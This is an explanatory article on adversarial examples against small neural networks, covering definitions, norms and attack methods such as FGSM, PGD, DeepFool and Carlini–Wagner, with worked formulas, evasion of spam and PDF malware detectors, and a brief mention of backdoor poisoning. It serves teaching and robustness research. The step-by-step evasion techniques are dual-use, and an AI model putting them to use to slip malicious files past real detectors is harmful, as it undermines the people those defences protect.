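# How simple neural networks are tricked into wrong outputs by attackers who know the method

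## What counts as fooling a small neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the function's outputs are mostly right. Many networks are classifiers, which assign each input, such as a photograph or an email, to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that the classifier gives a wrong answer, although the right answer has not changed. Researchers have built such inputs against spam filters, malware detectors and image recognisers. Adversarial examples are easiest to study in small networks, because a person can write out every step from the input to the answer.

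### The parts of a small network

Most experiments on small networks use MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each digit is a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, so the network receives 784 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network's task is to name the digit the writer meant. Another common set, CIFAR-10, holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries, and is much harder.

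The simplest classifier for this task is linear. For each of the ten digits, it has 784 weights, one per pixel, and a constant called the bias. It multiplies each pixel's value by its weight, then adds up the products and the bias. The total is that digit's logit, and the classifier picks the digit with the highest logit. If a pixel's weight for 7 is positive, ink at that pixel raises the logit for 7. The classifier has 7,850 adjustable numbers in total.

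A hidden layer sits between the pixels and the logits. Each unit in the layer computes its own weighted sum of the 784 pixels and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The logits are then weighted sums of the units' outputs. Without the ReLU, the two rounds of sums would be equivalent to one, and the network would be a linear classifier again. A network with 100 hidden units has 79,510 adjustable numbers. Convolutional networks need fewer weights because they apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The standard small example is LeNet, a digit-reading network from the 1990s. Linear classifiers, networks with one or a few hidden layers, and convolutional networks about the size of LeNet all count as small networks.

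Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The network converts its ten logits into ten probabilities that sum to 1 (a step called softmax), and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right digit. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss, or some other output, changes as each input to the calculation changes. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker can leave the weights unchanged, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjust the pixels to raise the loss.

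For a linear classifier, the gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels is simply that digit's list of weights, the same for every image. A hidden layer makes the gradient depend on the image. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, give the formula for a network with one hidden layer and a single output g between 0 and 1. Their units use an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, in place of the ReLU:

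∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

Here vₖᵢ is the weight from pixel i to hidden unit k, δₖ is that unit's output, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the final output. The sum runs over every path from the pixel to the final output. The factor g(1 − g) is nearly zero when g is close to 0 or 1, so a very confident network has a very small gradient, which mattered in their experiments.

### A definition with a budget

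Write f(x) for the class that the network outputs for an image x, and y for the right answer. A changed image x′ is an adversarial example when four things hold:

- f(x) = y: the network was right about the original.
- d(x, x′) ≤ ε: the change is no larger than ε, the perturbation budget.
- f(x′) ≠ y: the network is wrong about the changed image.
- The right answer for x′ is still y.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class. For a targeted attack, the third condition becomes f(x′) = t, where t is a class the attacker chose beforehand. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls these "error-generic" and "error-specific" attacks and uses "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs or users, so the meaning of "targeted" varies between papers. The paper also adds that every pixel must stay within its legal range and that the attacker may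 have to leave some pixels unchanged, such as the background behind a real object.

The distance d is a norm, which combines the changes to all 784 pixels into one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the ℓ₂ norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ₂ and 78.4 in ℓ₁, so a value of ε can't be interpreted without knowing the norm. According to Biggio and Roli, ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ budgets tend to produce a slight blur over the whole picture, while ℓ₁ budgets tend to produce a scatter of strongly altered pixels, like salt and pepper.

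The budget ε has no natural value either. Biggio and Roli recommend raising it step by step and plotting how far accuracy falls, because a classifier that does better on unaltered images may do worse as the changes get larger. Each point on the curve is a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

A computer can check the first three conditions. Checking the fourth requires somebody who knows the right answer, and this requirement causes nearly all the problems with the definition.

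### Failures of other kinds

An ordinary error involves no attacker. Any network will misclassify some of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, often ones that people also find hard, and the test error measures how often this happens. It doesn't estimate the rate of adversarial errors, because nobody chose the test digits to fool the network.

Random distortion is harder to classify. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016) reports a trial with InfiMNIST, a program that makes new digits by slightly shifting, turning or stretching the MNIST ones and adding noise. Of one million such digits, about 2.2 per cent fooled the LeNet networks in the trial. The paper calls the misread images adversarial examples, but by the definition above they look more like ordinary errors on slightly unusual digits, since the program chose its distortions without reference to any network. An attacker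 could still use random distortion by generating variants of one chosen digit and keeping any that the network gets wrong. It is hard to tell from the 2.2 per cent how often that would work, because the failures may cluster on digits that were barely legible to begin with. The figure does suggest that random distortion is a poor way to fool a network with a clearly written digit.

A network with ten outputs, one for each digit, classifies any image as a digit, even television static that no person would recognise as anything, and sometimes does so with high probability. One reason, according to Biggio and colleagues, is that training constrains the function where there are training examples but leaves its value relatively free far away from them. Static falls outside the definition because it has no right answer for a change to preserve. It still reveals a real defect, which will mislead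 a user who takes high probability as a sign of a readable digit.

Poisoning happens earlier than an adversarial example, when an attacker tampers with the training data and so changes the network itself. Biggio and Roli describe "backdoor" attacks in which someone doctors a network so that it classifies a stop sign bearing a certain mark as a speed-limit sign, then publishes the network for others to build on. This can look like an adversarial example to a bystander, who would see only a sign with an odd patch on it. But the backdoor attacker planted the weakness, whereas an adversarial example exploits one that honest training left behind.

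### Hard cases

Suppose an attacker alters a 3 until people read it as an 8. A network that then outputs 8 is right and has not been fooled, but a test that keeps the original label will count the output as an error. The same test will count an output of 3 as correct, although it is now wrong. If the budget, meaning the limit on how much the attacker may change the image, is too large, the test can therefore overcount or undercount the network's errors.

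The digit experiment by Biggio and colleagues comes close to this line. They trained a linear support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, on 100 digits to tell 3s from 7s. They then altered a 3 in steps of 10 grey levels, up to a total of 5,000, which is enough to turn about twenty pixels from black to white or shift every pixel by about 6 levels out of 255. One version of the attack only lowered the classifier's score for "3". The classifier then answered 7, though the image bore only a weak resemblance to a 7. The other version had the same limit but added a "mimicry term" that rewards likeness to real 7s, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. The first image is plainly an adversarial example. Whether the second is one depends on how people read it, a question that can't be settled with a norm. Experimenters usually avoid the question by choosing an ε so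 small that they can assume the original label still applies.

A visible smudge in the corner of the picture is an easier case. People still read a 3 with a smudge beside it as a 3, so the image qualifies if the smudge changes the network's answer and is within the budget. The change doesn't have to be invisible or the smallest that works, though people often assume it does. Biggio and Roli call this assumption a misconception. They argue that it arose because the best-known early work on image networks studied how sensitive the networks were, and the smallest change is the interesting one for that purpose. An attacker has no reason to use less than the full budget, and would prefer a confident error to a marginal one.

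The choice of norm determines which changes count. Turning a 4-by-4 block of pixels from black to white changes each of them by 1, which exceeds any ℓ∞ budget below the maximum. But the changes sum to only 16, which is within the 19.6 that Biggio and colleagues permitted (5,000 grey levels on the 0-to-1 scale). Changing every pixel in the image by 0.1 fits a modest ℓ∞ budget but far exceeds theirs. The digit remains readable in both cases. A network that resists every change within one budget may therefore still be fooled by harmless-looking changes outside it.

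Some handwritten digits are ambiguous even before an attacker alters them. Half the readers of a hastily written 4 may see a 9. MNIST gives each image only one label, so an experimenter who treats that label as the truth will count a switch from 4 to 9 as a successful attack, even though it is unclear whether the network made a mistake. It is better to leave such images out, or to count only those on which several readers agree both before and after the change. Some other tasks are less ambiguous because the right answer does not depend on appearance. For example, a PDF file that carries a working exploit is malicious however odd it looks.

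### From spam filters to digit networks

Spam was the first case that researchers worked out in detail. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated it as a game between a filter and a spammer, in which each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, and a sensible spammer won't change a message so much that it stops selling the product. The filter was naive Bayes, which learns how strongly each word points to spam or to legitimate mail and adds up the evidence, so it behaves as a linear classifier. On a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list, it missed 94 of the spam messages. When the researchers let the spammer add up to 20 words to each message, beginning with the words most typical of legitimate mail, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the filter missed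 408.

For some years, researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool than linear ones. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tried to get malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, and that their most aggressive strategy worked for 0.025 per cent of the files. But that strategy was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was little evidence of how the detector would fare against an attack designed for it. Biggio and colleagues developed such an attack the same year, using the gradient of the classifier under attack.

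Their main test was also on PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past a linear classifier. Networks with one hidden layer resisted much better at first, because their output was nearly flat far from the boundary between the classes and the gradient was too small to guide the attack. Many more attacks succeeded once the mimicry term drew the search towards legitimate files, so these networks had seemed strong partly because the first attack was weak.

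That paper reports an attack on a linear classifier with the MNIST digits, as does *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes a software library that reproduces the demonstration. The paper's attacks on neural networks used only PDF files. Biggio and Roli are therefore slightly wrong to describe the digits as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy and colleagues, describes attacks on networks that classify handwritten digits. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers wanted to find out what features deep networks had learned, rather than to study security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the output, and expected it to show up in the background or in the shape of the object, but it was almost imperceptible. They tested networks on large photographic data sets and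 on MNIST, where the models included simple fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) summarises the earlier findings. The search used a standard optimisation routine, kept the pixels within their legal range, and reliably found adversarial examples. The same example often fooled networks with a different architecture or networks trained on a different part of the data, so a quirk of one training run is unlikely to be the cause. Softmax regression, the linear classifier with ten logits described above, was also vulnerable. It has no hidden layers, so the weakness does not require depth, although many readers took it for a flaw of deep networks in particular.

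## How an attacker computes a misleading input

An attacker with a copy of the network can use its weights to calculate how each pixel affects the output. For a linear classifier, one formula gives the most damaging change exactly. A hidden layer makes that change hard to find exactly, so most attacks treat the network as linear for one small step. Many then repeat the step from the altered input.

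### The best change to a linear classifier

Suppose a linear classifier has to tell 3s from 7s. With only two classes it needs only one logit, z, and it answers 3 when z is positive:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts the logit z into the probability that the digit is a 3. An attacker who wants a 3 to be classified as a 7 adds an amount δᵢ to each pixel i, which changes z by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. This sum doesn't depend on the bias or the original image, so the attacker can compute the pixel changes once and use them on every 3.

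Under an ℓ∞ budget no δᵢ may be larger than ε in either direction, so pixel i can lower the logit by at most ε|wᵢ|. It does so when δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ), where sign(wᵢ) is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. The attacker removes ink where ink counts towards a 3 and adds it where it counts against. Since the budget limits each pixel separately, every pixel can reach its own maximum at the same time, and the logit falls by

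ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

No other change within the budget lowers it further. Lecture notes from MIT give the same derivation for a linear model.

If a classifier has 784 inputs, every weight is 0.05 or −0.05, and ε is 0.1, the attack lowers the logit by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. An original logit of 2 gives the right answer a probability of 88 per cent. The attack lowers the logit to −1.92 and the probability to 13 per cent.

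Now suppose the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1. Each pixel still moves the logit by 0.005, but about half of them move it the wrong way, so most of the effect cancels. The typical shift (the standard deviation) is 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, which leaves the probability between about 87 and 89 per cent. The attacker who knew the signs of the weights got 28 times the effect by changing each pixel by the same amount. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so the advantage grows with the size of the image.

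The calculation doesn't account for the allowed range of pixel values. A pixel already at 0 can't go lower, and most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. If half of the prescribed changes would leave the range, the shift is only 1.96 and the logit ends at 0.04, so the network still classifies the input correctly, by a small margin. The attacker then needs a budget slightly above 0.102, so the range makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

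The blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* gives an example with ten inputs, ranging from −4 to 5, and weights of 1 or −1. The logit starts at −3, which corresponds to a probability of 5 per cent. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the logit to 2 and the probability to 88 per cent. With 784 inputs and weights of the same size, moving each input by only about 0.006 would raise the logit by the same amount. Real classifiers with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, which partly offsets this effect.

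The same post describes a linear classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with each picture shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. To make the classifier answer "goldfish", the experimenter added a fraction of the goldfish weights to the picture. The classifier was right only about 3 per cent of the time even on unaltered pictures, so it is not surprising that it could be fooled. A version trained with heavy regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small, needed more visible changes before it gave the chosen answer, as the formula predicts, but its accuracy was only 1.6 per cent.

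In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested the attack on a better classifier. They trained logistic regression, the two-class classifier above with the usual loss, to separate MNIST 3s from 7s. It got 1.6 per cent of the images wrong, and 99 per cent after they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. The pattern of signs they added doesn't look related to 3s or 7s to a person.

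A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and it leaves visible grey speckle. The paper defends this budget in a footnote. MNIST pixels are nearly all "ink" or "no ink", so a change of 0.25 leaves inked pixels near 0.75 or above and blank ones near 0.25 or below, and human observers read the digits "without difficulty". The paper offers no measurement of this, but it is easy to believe because rounding each pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1 would nearly restore the original. A budget above 0.5 would be too large to justify. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker could then turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could read.

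### A ReLU network attacked by hand

With a hidden layer, the effect of a pixel depends on which units are active. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how an attacker deals with this:

z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1

The network answers "yes" when z is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.4), the correct answer is "yes". The first unit outputs 1.0 and the second outputs 0.2, so z = 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5.

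Both units are active, so near this input each ReLU passes its sum through unchanged. Raising x₁ slightly raises both units' outputs at rate 1. Their output weights are 1 and −2, so z changes at rate 1 − 2 = −1. Raising x₂ raises the first unit's output at rate 1 and lowers the second's at rate 1, so z changes at rate 1 + 2 = 3. The gradient of z is therefore (−1, 3).

To lower z, the attacker moves each input by ε against the sign of its gradient, so x₁ goes up and x₂ goes down. The new input is (0.6 + ε, 0.4 − ε). The first unit still outputs 1.0 because the two changes cancel in the sum. The second outputs 0.2 + 2ε, so z becomes 0.5 − 4ε. The answer flips once ε exceeds 0.125. With ε = 0.15, the input is (0.75, 0.25) and z is −0.1.

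The factor of 4 is the sum of the absolute gradient values, 1 + 3, as in the linear formula with the gradient in place of the weights. The result is exact here because neither unit switched off during the step. In a larger network, many units will switch on or off during the step, so the gradient at the starting point gives only an estimate.

### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* turned this calculation into a general attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x whose right answer is y, and ∇ₓL for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The adversarial example is

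x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the right answer.
2. Work backwards through the layers to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel.
3. Keep only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and multiply it by ε.
4. Add the result to the image, and set any pixel that has left the legal range back to the nearest legal value.

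In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which makes that class more probable.

The sign function matters because an ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel change by the full ε, so there is no reason to change a pixel less because its gradient is small. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used package of attacks, prints the formula without the sign function. Programming that version would produce a different attack, which hardly alters the image when the network is very confident and the gradient is nearly zero.

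FGSM gives the best possible attack on a two-class linear classifier. With ten classes it is an approximation, even without a hidden layer. In that case, the gradient of the loss is the average of the ten lists of weights, with each list weighted by its digit's probability, minus the list for the right digit. The probabilities change as the image changes, so the best direction at the start of the step may not be the best at the end.

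The approximation was good enough that, at ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9 per cent of the altered MNIST test digits, Goodfellow and his co-authors reported in 2014. A maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4 per cent. The softmax classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 79.3 per cent, and the maxout network 97.6 per cent. The maxout network was therefore wrong slightly less often, but its stated confidence would have given users less warning of its errors. These results cover one attack at a single, large value of ε, on networks with no special protection.

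Later experiments on small networks had similar results. Mądry and his co-authors trained a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, which classified 99.2 per cent of test digits correctly. FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced this to 6.4 per cent. An informal experiment in the blog post *Breaking Neural Nets with Adversarial Examples* used a smaller ε of 0.1 on a three-layer network without convolutions, and accuracy fell from 97 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The networks and training differed, so the comparison is limited, but the blog result suggests that the attack doesn't depend on the heavy speckle produced by ε = 0.25.

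An attacker can even compute a misleading input without the loss. Skycak, in *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment*, trained an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 units. For a unit that responds to 0s, he multiplied the weights along each path from a pixel to the unit and added up the products, which gives the gradient the unit would have if every earlier unit were active. The resulting pattern looked like random noise. When he overlaid it on a 7 that the network had classified correctly, the network classified the combined image as a 0 with high confidence. He gives no success rate, so the example only illustrates that such a crude approximation can work.

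Researchers disagree about why one straight step works so well on a network that isn't linear. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that common networks behave almost linearly because their designers made them easy to train. Its evidence is a plot of a maxout network's ten logits as one image moves along the FGSM direction. The lines consist of long straight pieces, and the wrong answer persists over a wide range of ε. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the premise that networks behave almost linearly. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. The study found that the line from an image to its FGSM counterpart crosses many regions, and tends to cross more than a line in a random direction.

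That finding shows that the network is not exactly linear around an image. This matters less for the attack, which only needs the slope to stay roughly the same from one region to the next, as it can across many small regions. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested something similar with a different attack. They tracked the target digit's logit along the straight line from each of 1,000 images to its adversarial example, and found that its values fit a straight line with a correlation above 0.9. Later theorems about networks with random weights give conditions under which a single step is enough.

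Unlike the other networks in the 2014 paper, the radial-basis-function (RBF) network had little confidence in its wrong answers. An RBF network compares the image with stored centres, and its output for a class is high only near that class's centre and falls towards zero in every direction away from it, whereas a linear classifier's logit keeps growing as the image moves further in the direction of the weights. FGSM at ε = 0.25 made the RBF network wrong on 55.4 per cent of the test digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on unaltered digits.

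The network still misread more than half of the digits, so the paper is too generous in calling such networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples. The result supports only the weaker claim that a user could reject most of the mistakes by setting a confidence threshold. Even that is uncertain, because the attack only raised the loss for the right answer, and an attacker who knew about the threshold would try to raise the confidence in a wrong one. The network also generalised poorly, and deeper versions with enough of this behaviour to resist the attack fitted even their training data badly. The idea has still attracted later work. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), for example, aims at networks that answer "I don't know" when an input is unfamiliar.

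### Repeating the step

A single step uses the gradient at the original image only. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget if a step takes it outside. The projection is easy under an ℓ∞ budget. It moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to exactly ε away, and any pixel outside the legal range back to the edge of that range. The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly confusing because the attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.

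The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget instead of the original image, repeats the procedure from several such points, and keeps any image that the network gets wrong. For MNIST, Mądry and his co-authors used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, and up to 20 random starts.

The tiny ReLU network shows why the random starts matter. For the input (0.4, 0.6), z is 0.9 and "yes" is again the right answer. Because x₁ is smaller than x₂, the second unit is off, and the gradient is (1, 1). With ε = 0.35, FGSM lowers both inputs to (0.05, 0.25), where z is still 0.2. PGD from the original input reaches the same point after 40 small steps, because the second unit stays off and the gradient never changes. But z is −0.1 at (0.75, 0.25), which is also within the budget. Both attacks miss that point because the second unit, the one that can pull z below zero, doesn't affect the gradient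 while it is off.

A random start can land where x₁ is larger than x₂. There the second unit is on, the gradient is (−1, 3), and the steps lead straight to (0.75, 0.25). About a quarter of the points within the budget are in that region, so a single random start usually fails, but at least one of twenty would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

Real networks seem to be easier to attack than this example. Mądry and his co-authors ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, often far apart, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. The evidence is good for the networks they examined, but it isn't a proof. They acknowledge that isolated points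 with a much higher loss could exist in places that gradient steps rarely reach.

The extra steps matter most on networks that are hard to fool. A network that the same researchers had trained to resist attacks at ε = 0.3 misclassified 4.4 per cent of test digits under FGSM and 10.7 per cent under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts. Testing it with FGSM alone would have made it look more resistant than it was.

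### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD spend a fixed budget on making the loss as large as possible. An experimenter may instead want to know how small a change would have been enough. For a two-class linear classifier there is again a formula. The boundary between the classes is the set of images with z = 0, and the shortest way to it, measured in ℓ₂, is straight along the weights:

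r = −(z / ‖w‖₂²) · w

where ‖w‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. In the example with 784 weights of size 0.05 and a logit of 2, that sum is 1.96. Each pixel has to change by 0.051, and the ℓ₂ length of the whole change is 1.43. The earlier budget of 0.1 was about twice what the attacker needed.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended this to networks with hidden layers. Its algorithm replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current image, moves the image to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new image until the answer changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class and moves towards the nearest one. Because the process tends to end exactly on the boundary, the algorithm multiplies the total change by 1.02 to move the image across.

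On the tiny network at (0.6, 0.4), z is 0.5 and the squared components of the gradient (−1, 3) add up to 10, so the change is −0.5/10 = −0.05 times the gradient, or (0.05, −0.15). At the new input, (0.65, 0.25), z is exactly 0, and the extra 2 per cent makes it negative. The change has an ℓ₂ length of 0.158, compared with 0.177 for the smallest sign step that reaches the boundary. The paper also gives a version for the ℓ∞ norm, which divides z by the sum of the absolute gradient values. Here the result is 0.5/4 = 0.125, the threshold found earlier by hand.

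DeepFool's inventors say it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change, and it fails to do so for the input (0.4, 0.6). The gradient there is (1, 1), so the algorithm lowers both inputs by 0.45 and arrives at (−0.05, 0.15). This change has length 0.64 and takes x₁ below zero, which the printed algorithm has no step to prevent. A legal change of length 0.41, to (0.53, 0.21), reaches the boundary on the side where the second unit is on.

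To fool a network with hidden layers of 500 and 150 units, DeepFool changed images of real digits by an average of 11 per cent of their length in ℓ₂. The optimisation routine that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 needed 12 per cent, and FGSM needed 39 per cent. DeepFool took 50 milliseconds per image on a laptop, compared with 10 milliseconds for FGSM and more than two seconds for the 2013 routine. The comparison of image changes is harsh on FGSM, which is designed for a different norm. FGSM also had to use one ε for all images, chosen so that 90 per cent of them were misclassified, while DeepFool could stop as soon as each image crossed the boundary.

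The Carlini–Wagner attack treats the search as a single optimisation problem. For a chosen wrong class t, it looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second is a penalty that falls to zero when the network answers t:

f(x′) = max(largest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ)

With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling once the score for t equals the highest score among the other classes. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the score for t is higher by κ, so the network makes the error with more confidence.

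The constant c sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the size of the change. In the tiny network, the attacker wants to change the input (0.6, 0.4) so that the answer is no longer "yes", so the penalty equals z while z is positive. With c = 0.05, the best change is (0.025, −0.075), which halves z to 0.25 and leaves the answer the same. With c = 0.1, it is (0.05, −0.15), which just reaches the boundary, as DeepFool did. A larger c brings no benefit when κ is 0, and on a real network it can make the search move too quickly towards the target, by a route that changes the input more than necessary. The attack therefore looks for the smallest c that works by repeatedly narrowing the interval that contains it.

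Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties. The worst, the usual training loss, produced changes up to three times as large as the best. This loss is nearly flat around a confidently classified image and becomes steep near the boundary. In their measurements, the average gradient grew from about one millionth at the original image to one half at the adversarial example, so no single value of c suits both ends of the path. The logits change much more evenly, which is why f uses them.

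The attack must also produce a valid image. It writes each pixel as (tanh(v) + 1)/2 and searches over v. Because tanh(v) always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The attack then rounds each pixel to one of the 256 grey levels that an image file can store. Rounding can undo very small changes, and if this corrects the network's answer, the attack adjusts single pixels by one level until the answer is wrong again.

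Carlini and Wagner also made an ℓ∞ version of their attack. Minimising the largest change directly works badly, because the gradient then acts on only one pixel at a time. Their version penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth whenever the attack succeeds. They compared it with FGSM and with an iterative sign attack, which is essentially PGD without the random start, on a network with four convolutional layers that classified 99.5 per cent of MNIST test digits correctly. For each of 1,000 images, they looked for the smallest ε at which each attack produced a particular wrong digit.

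| Attack | Easiest wrong digit | Random wrong digit | Hardest wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.22 (100% succeeded) | 0.26 (42%) | none (0%) |
| Iterative sign attack | 0.14 (100%) | 0.19 (100%) | 0.26 (100%) |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ version | 0.13 (100%) | 0.16 (100%) | 0.23 (100%) |

The figures outside the brackets are average changes over successful attempts only, so the 0.26 for FGSM leaves out the 58 per cent of images on which it failed at every ε. Most of the improvement comes from taking more than one step. The more elaborate optimisation reduces the change by another 0.01 to 0.03, which is a small gain for an attacker but matters to someone measuring the smallest change that fools the network. The gain was larger in ℓ₂, where the average change was 1.36 for the easiest wrong digit, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool. However, DeepFool had only one attempt per image, while the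 1.36 is the best of nine targeted attacks.

A third version minimises the number of altered pixels. It runs the ℓ₂ attack, restores the pixel whose change contributed least, keeps that pixel fixed, and repeats with the remaining pixels until the attack fails. On average, changing 16 of the 784 pixels was enough to make the network classify a digit as a different, randomly chosen one. These changes were visible, unlike nearly all of the ℓ₂ ones. Making the network classify a 7 as a 6 was the hardest case under every norm.

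The closer search takes more computing time. FGSM needs one gradient per image, and PGD with 40 steps needs 40. In their experiments on the choice of penalty, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradients, though they note that 1,000 steps usually come within 5 per cent of the best result. Even so, none of the attacks took longer than a few minutes per image. Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to break a particular defence, and it became a standard test for others. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as generally stronger than FGSM and as needing more computation.

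The smallest change found for each image also gives a robust accuracy for every budget. At a budget ε, robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classified correctly and for which the attack needed a change larger than ε. Any error in this figure makes it too high, because a better search might find a smaller change.

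## What the attacker needs to know

FGSM, PGD and the attacks that search for the smallest change all need a gradient, which the attacker normally computes from a copy of the network's weights. A company can protect its network somewhat by keeping the weights on its own server, because an attacker without them usually has to make larger changes to the input and succeeds less often. But researchers have fooled small networks while seeing only the labels the networks returned.

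### Four kinds of knowledge

People who say that an attacker "knows the method" may mean any of four things:

- The attacker knows an attack algorithm such as FGSM. This takes no inside information, since the formula is in a published paper and free software runs it. But the algorithm is useless until the attacker has a network from which to compute a gradient.
- The attacker knows the weights and how the layers fit together. The gradient is then exact for every input, and the attacker can try out changed images on a private computer, where the network's owner can't see the failures.
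- The attacker knows the training data or the design, such as the number of layers or the way the system turns a file into numbers. This doesn't provide the gradient, but it helps the attacker train a similar network and use that network's gradient instead.
- The attacker knows the defence, for example a step that cleans up images before the network classifies them. The attacker can then allow for that step, and many published defences have failed for this reason.

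*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it, which means sending it inputs and reading the answers. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, or may have other data from the same source as the training data.

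This white-box definition, read strictly, requires more knowledge than most white-box attacks use. PGD needs the weights and architecture but not the training data, so under it someone who downloads a published network and runs PGD on it would count as a gray-box attacker. The guide leaves out the training data when it later describes white-box attacks in detail, and most papers do the same. "Black-box" is also a loose term, because it covers both attackers who receive ten probabilities for each query and those who receive only the winning label, although the first group learns much more.

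### Perfect and limited knowledge in the PDF experiment

The 2013 PDF experiments by Biggio and colleagues included an early test of how much it matters whether the attacker has the weights. An attacker with "perfect knowledge" had the trained detector. An attacker with "limited knowledge" knew which keywords the detector counted and what type of classifier it was, but didn't have the trained detector or its training files. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of attacks on PDF detectors, calls the second case gray-box access.

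The researchers collected 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, split them at random into two halves, and trained the target on one half. The attacker with limited knowledge took 100 files from the other half, ran them through the target to get labels, and trained a "surrogate" classifier on those labels. The attacker then followed the surrogate's gradient to choose which keywords to add, and tried the altered files on the target. The researchers used five different splits, with five surrogates for each target. They set every detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of harmless files, and counted how many malicious files got through as the number of added keywords rose to 50.

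In the basic version of the attack, the attacker with limited knowledge succeeded only slightly less often than the one with perfect knowledge. Surrogates trained on the files' true labels did about as well as those trained on the target's labels, because the target classified nearly all of the files correctly. Against networks with a hidden layer, both attackers needed the mimicry term described earlier.

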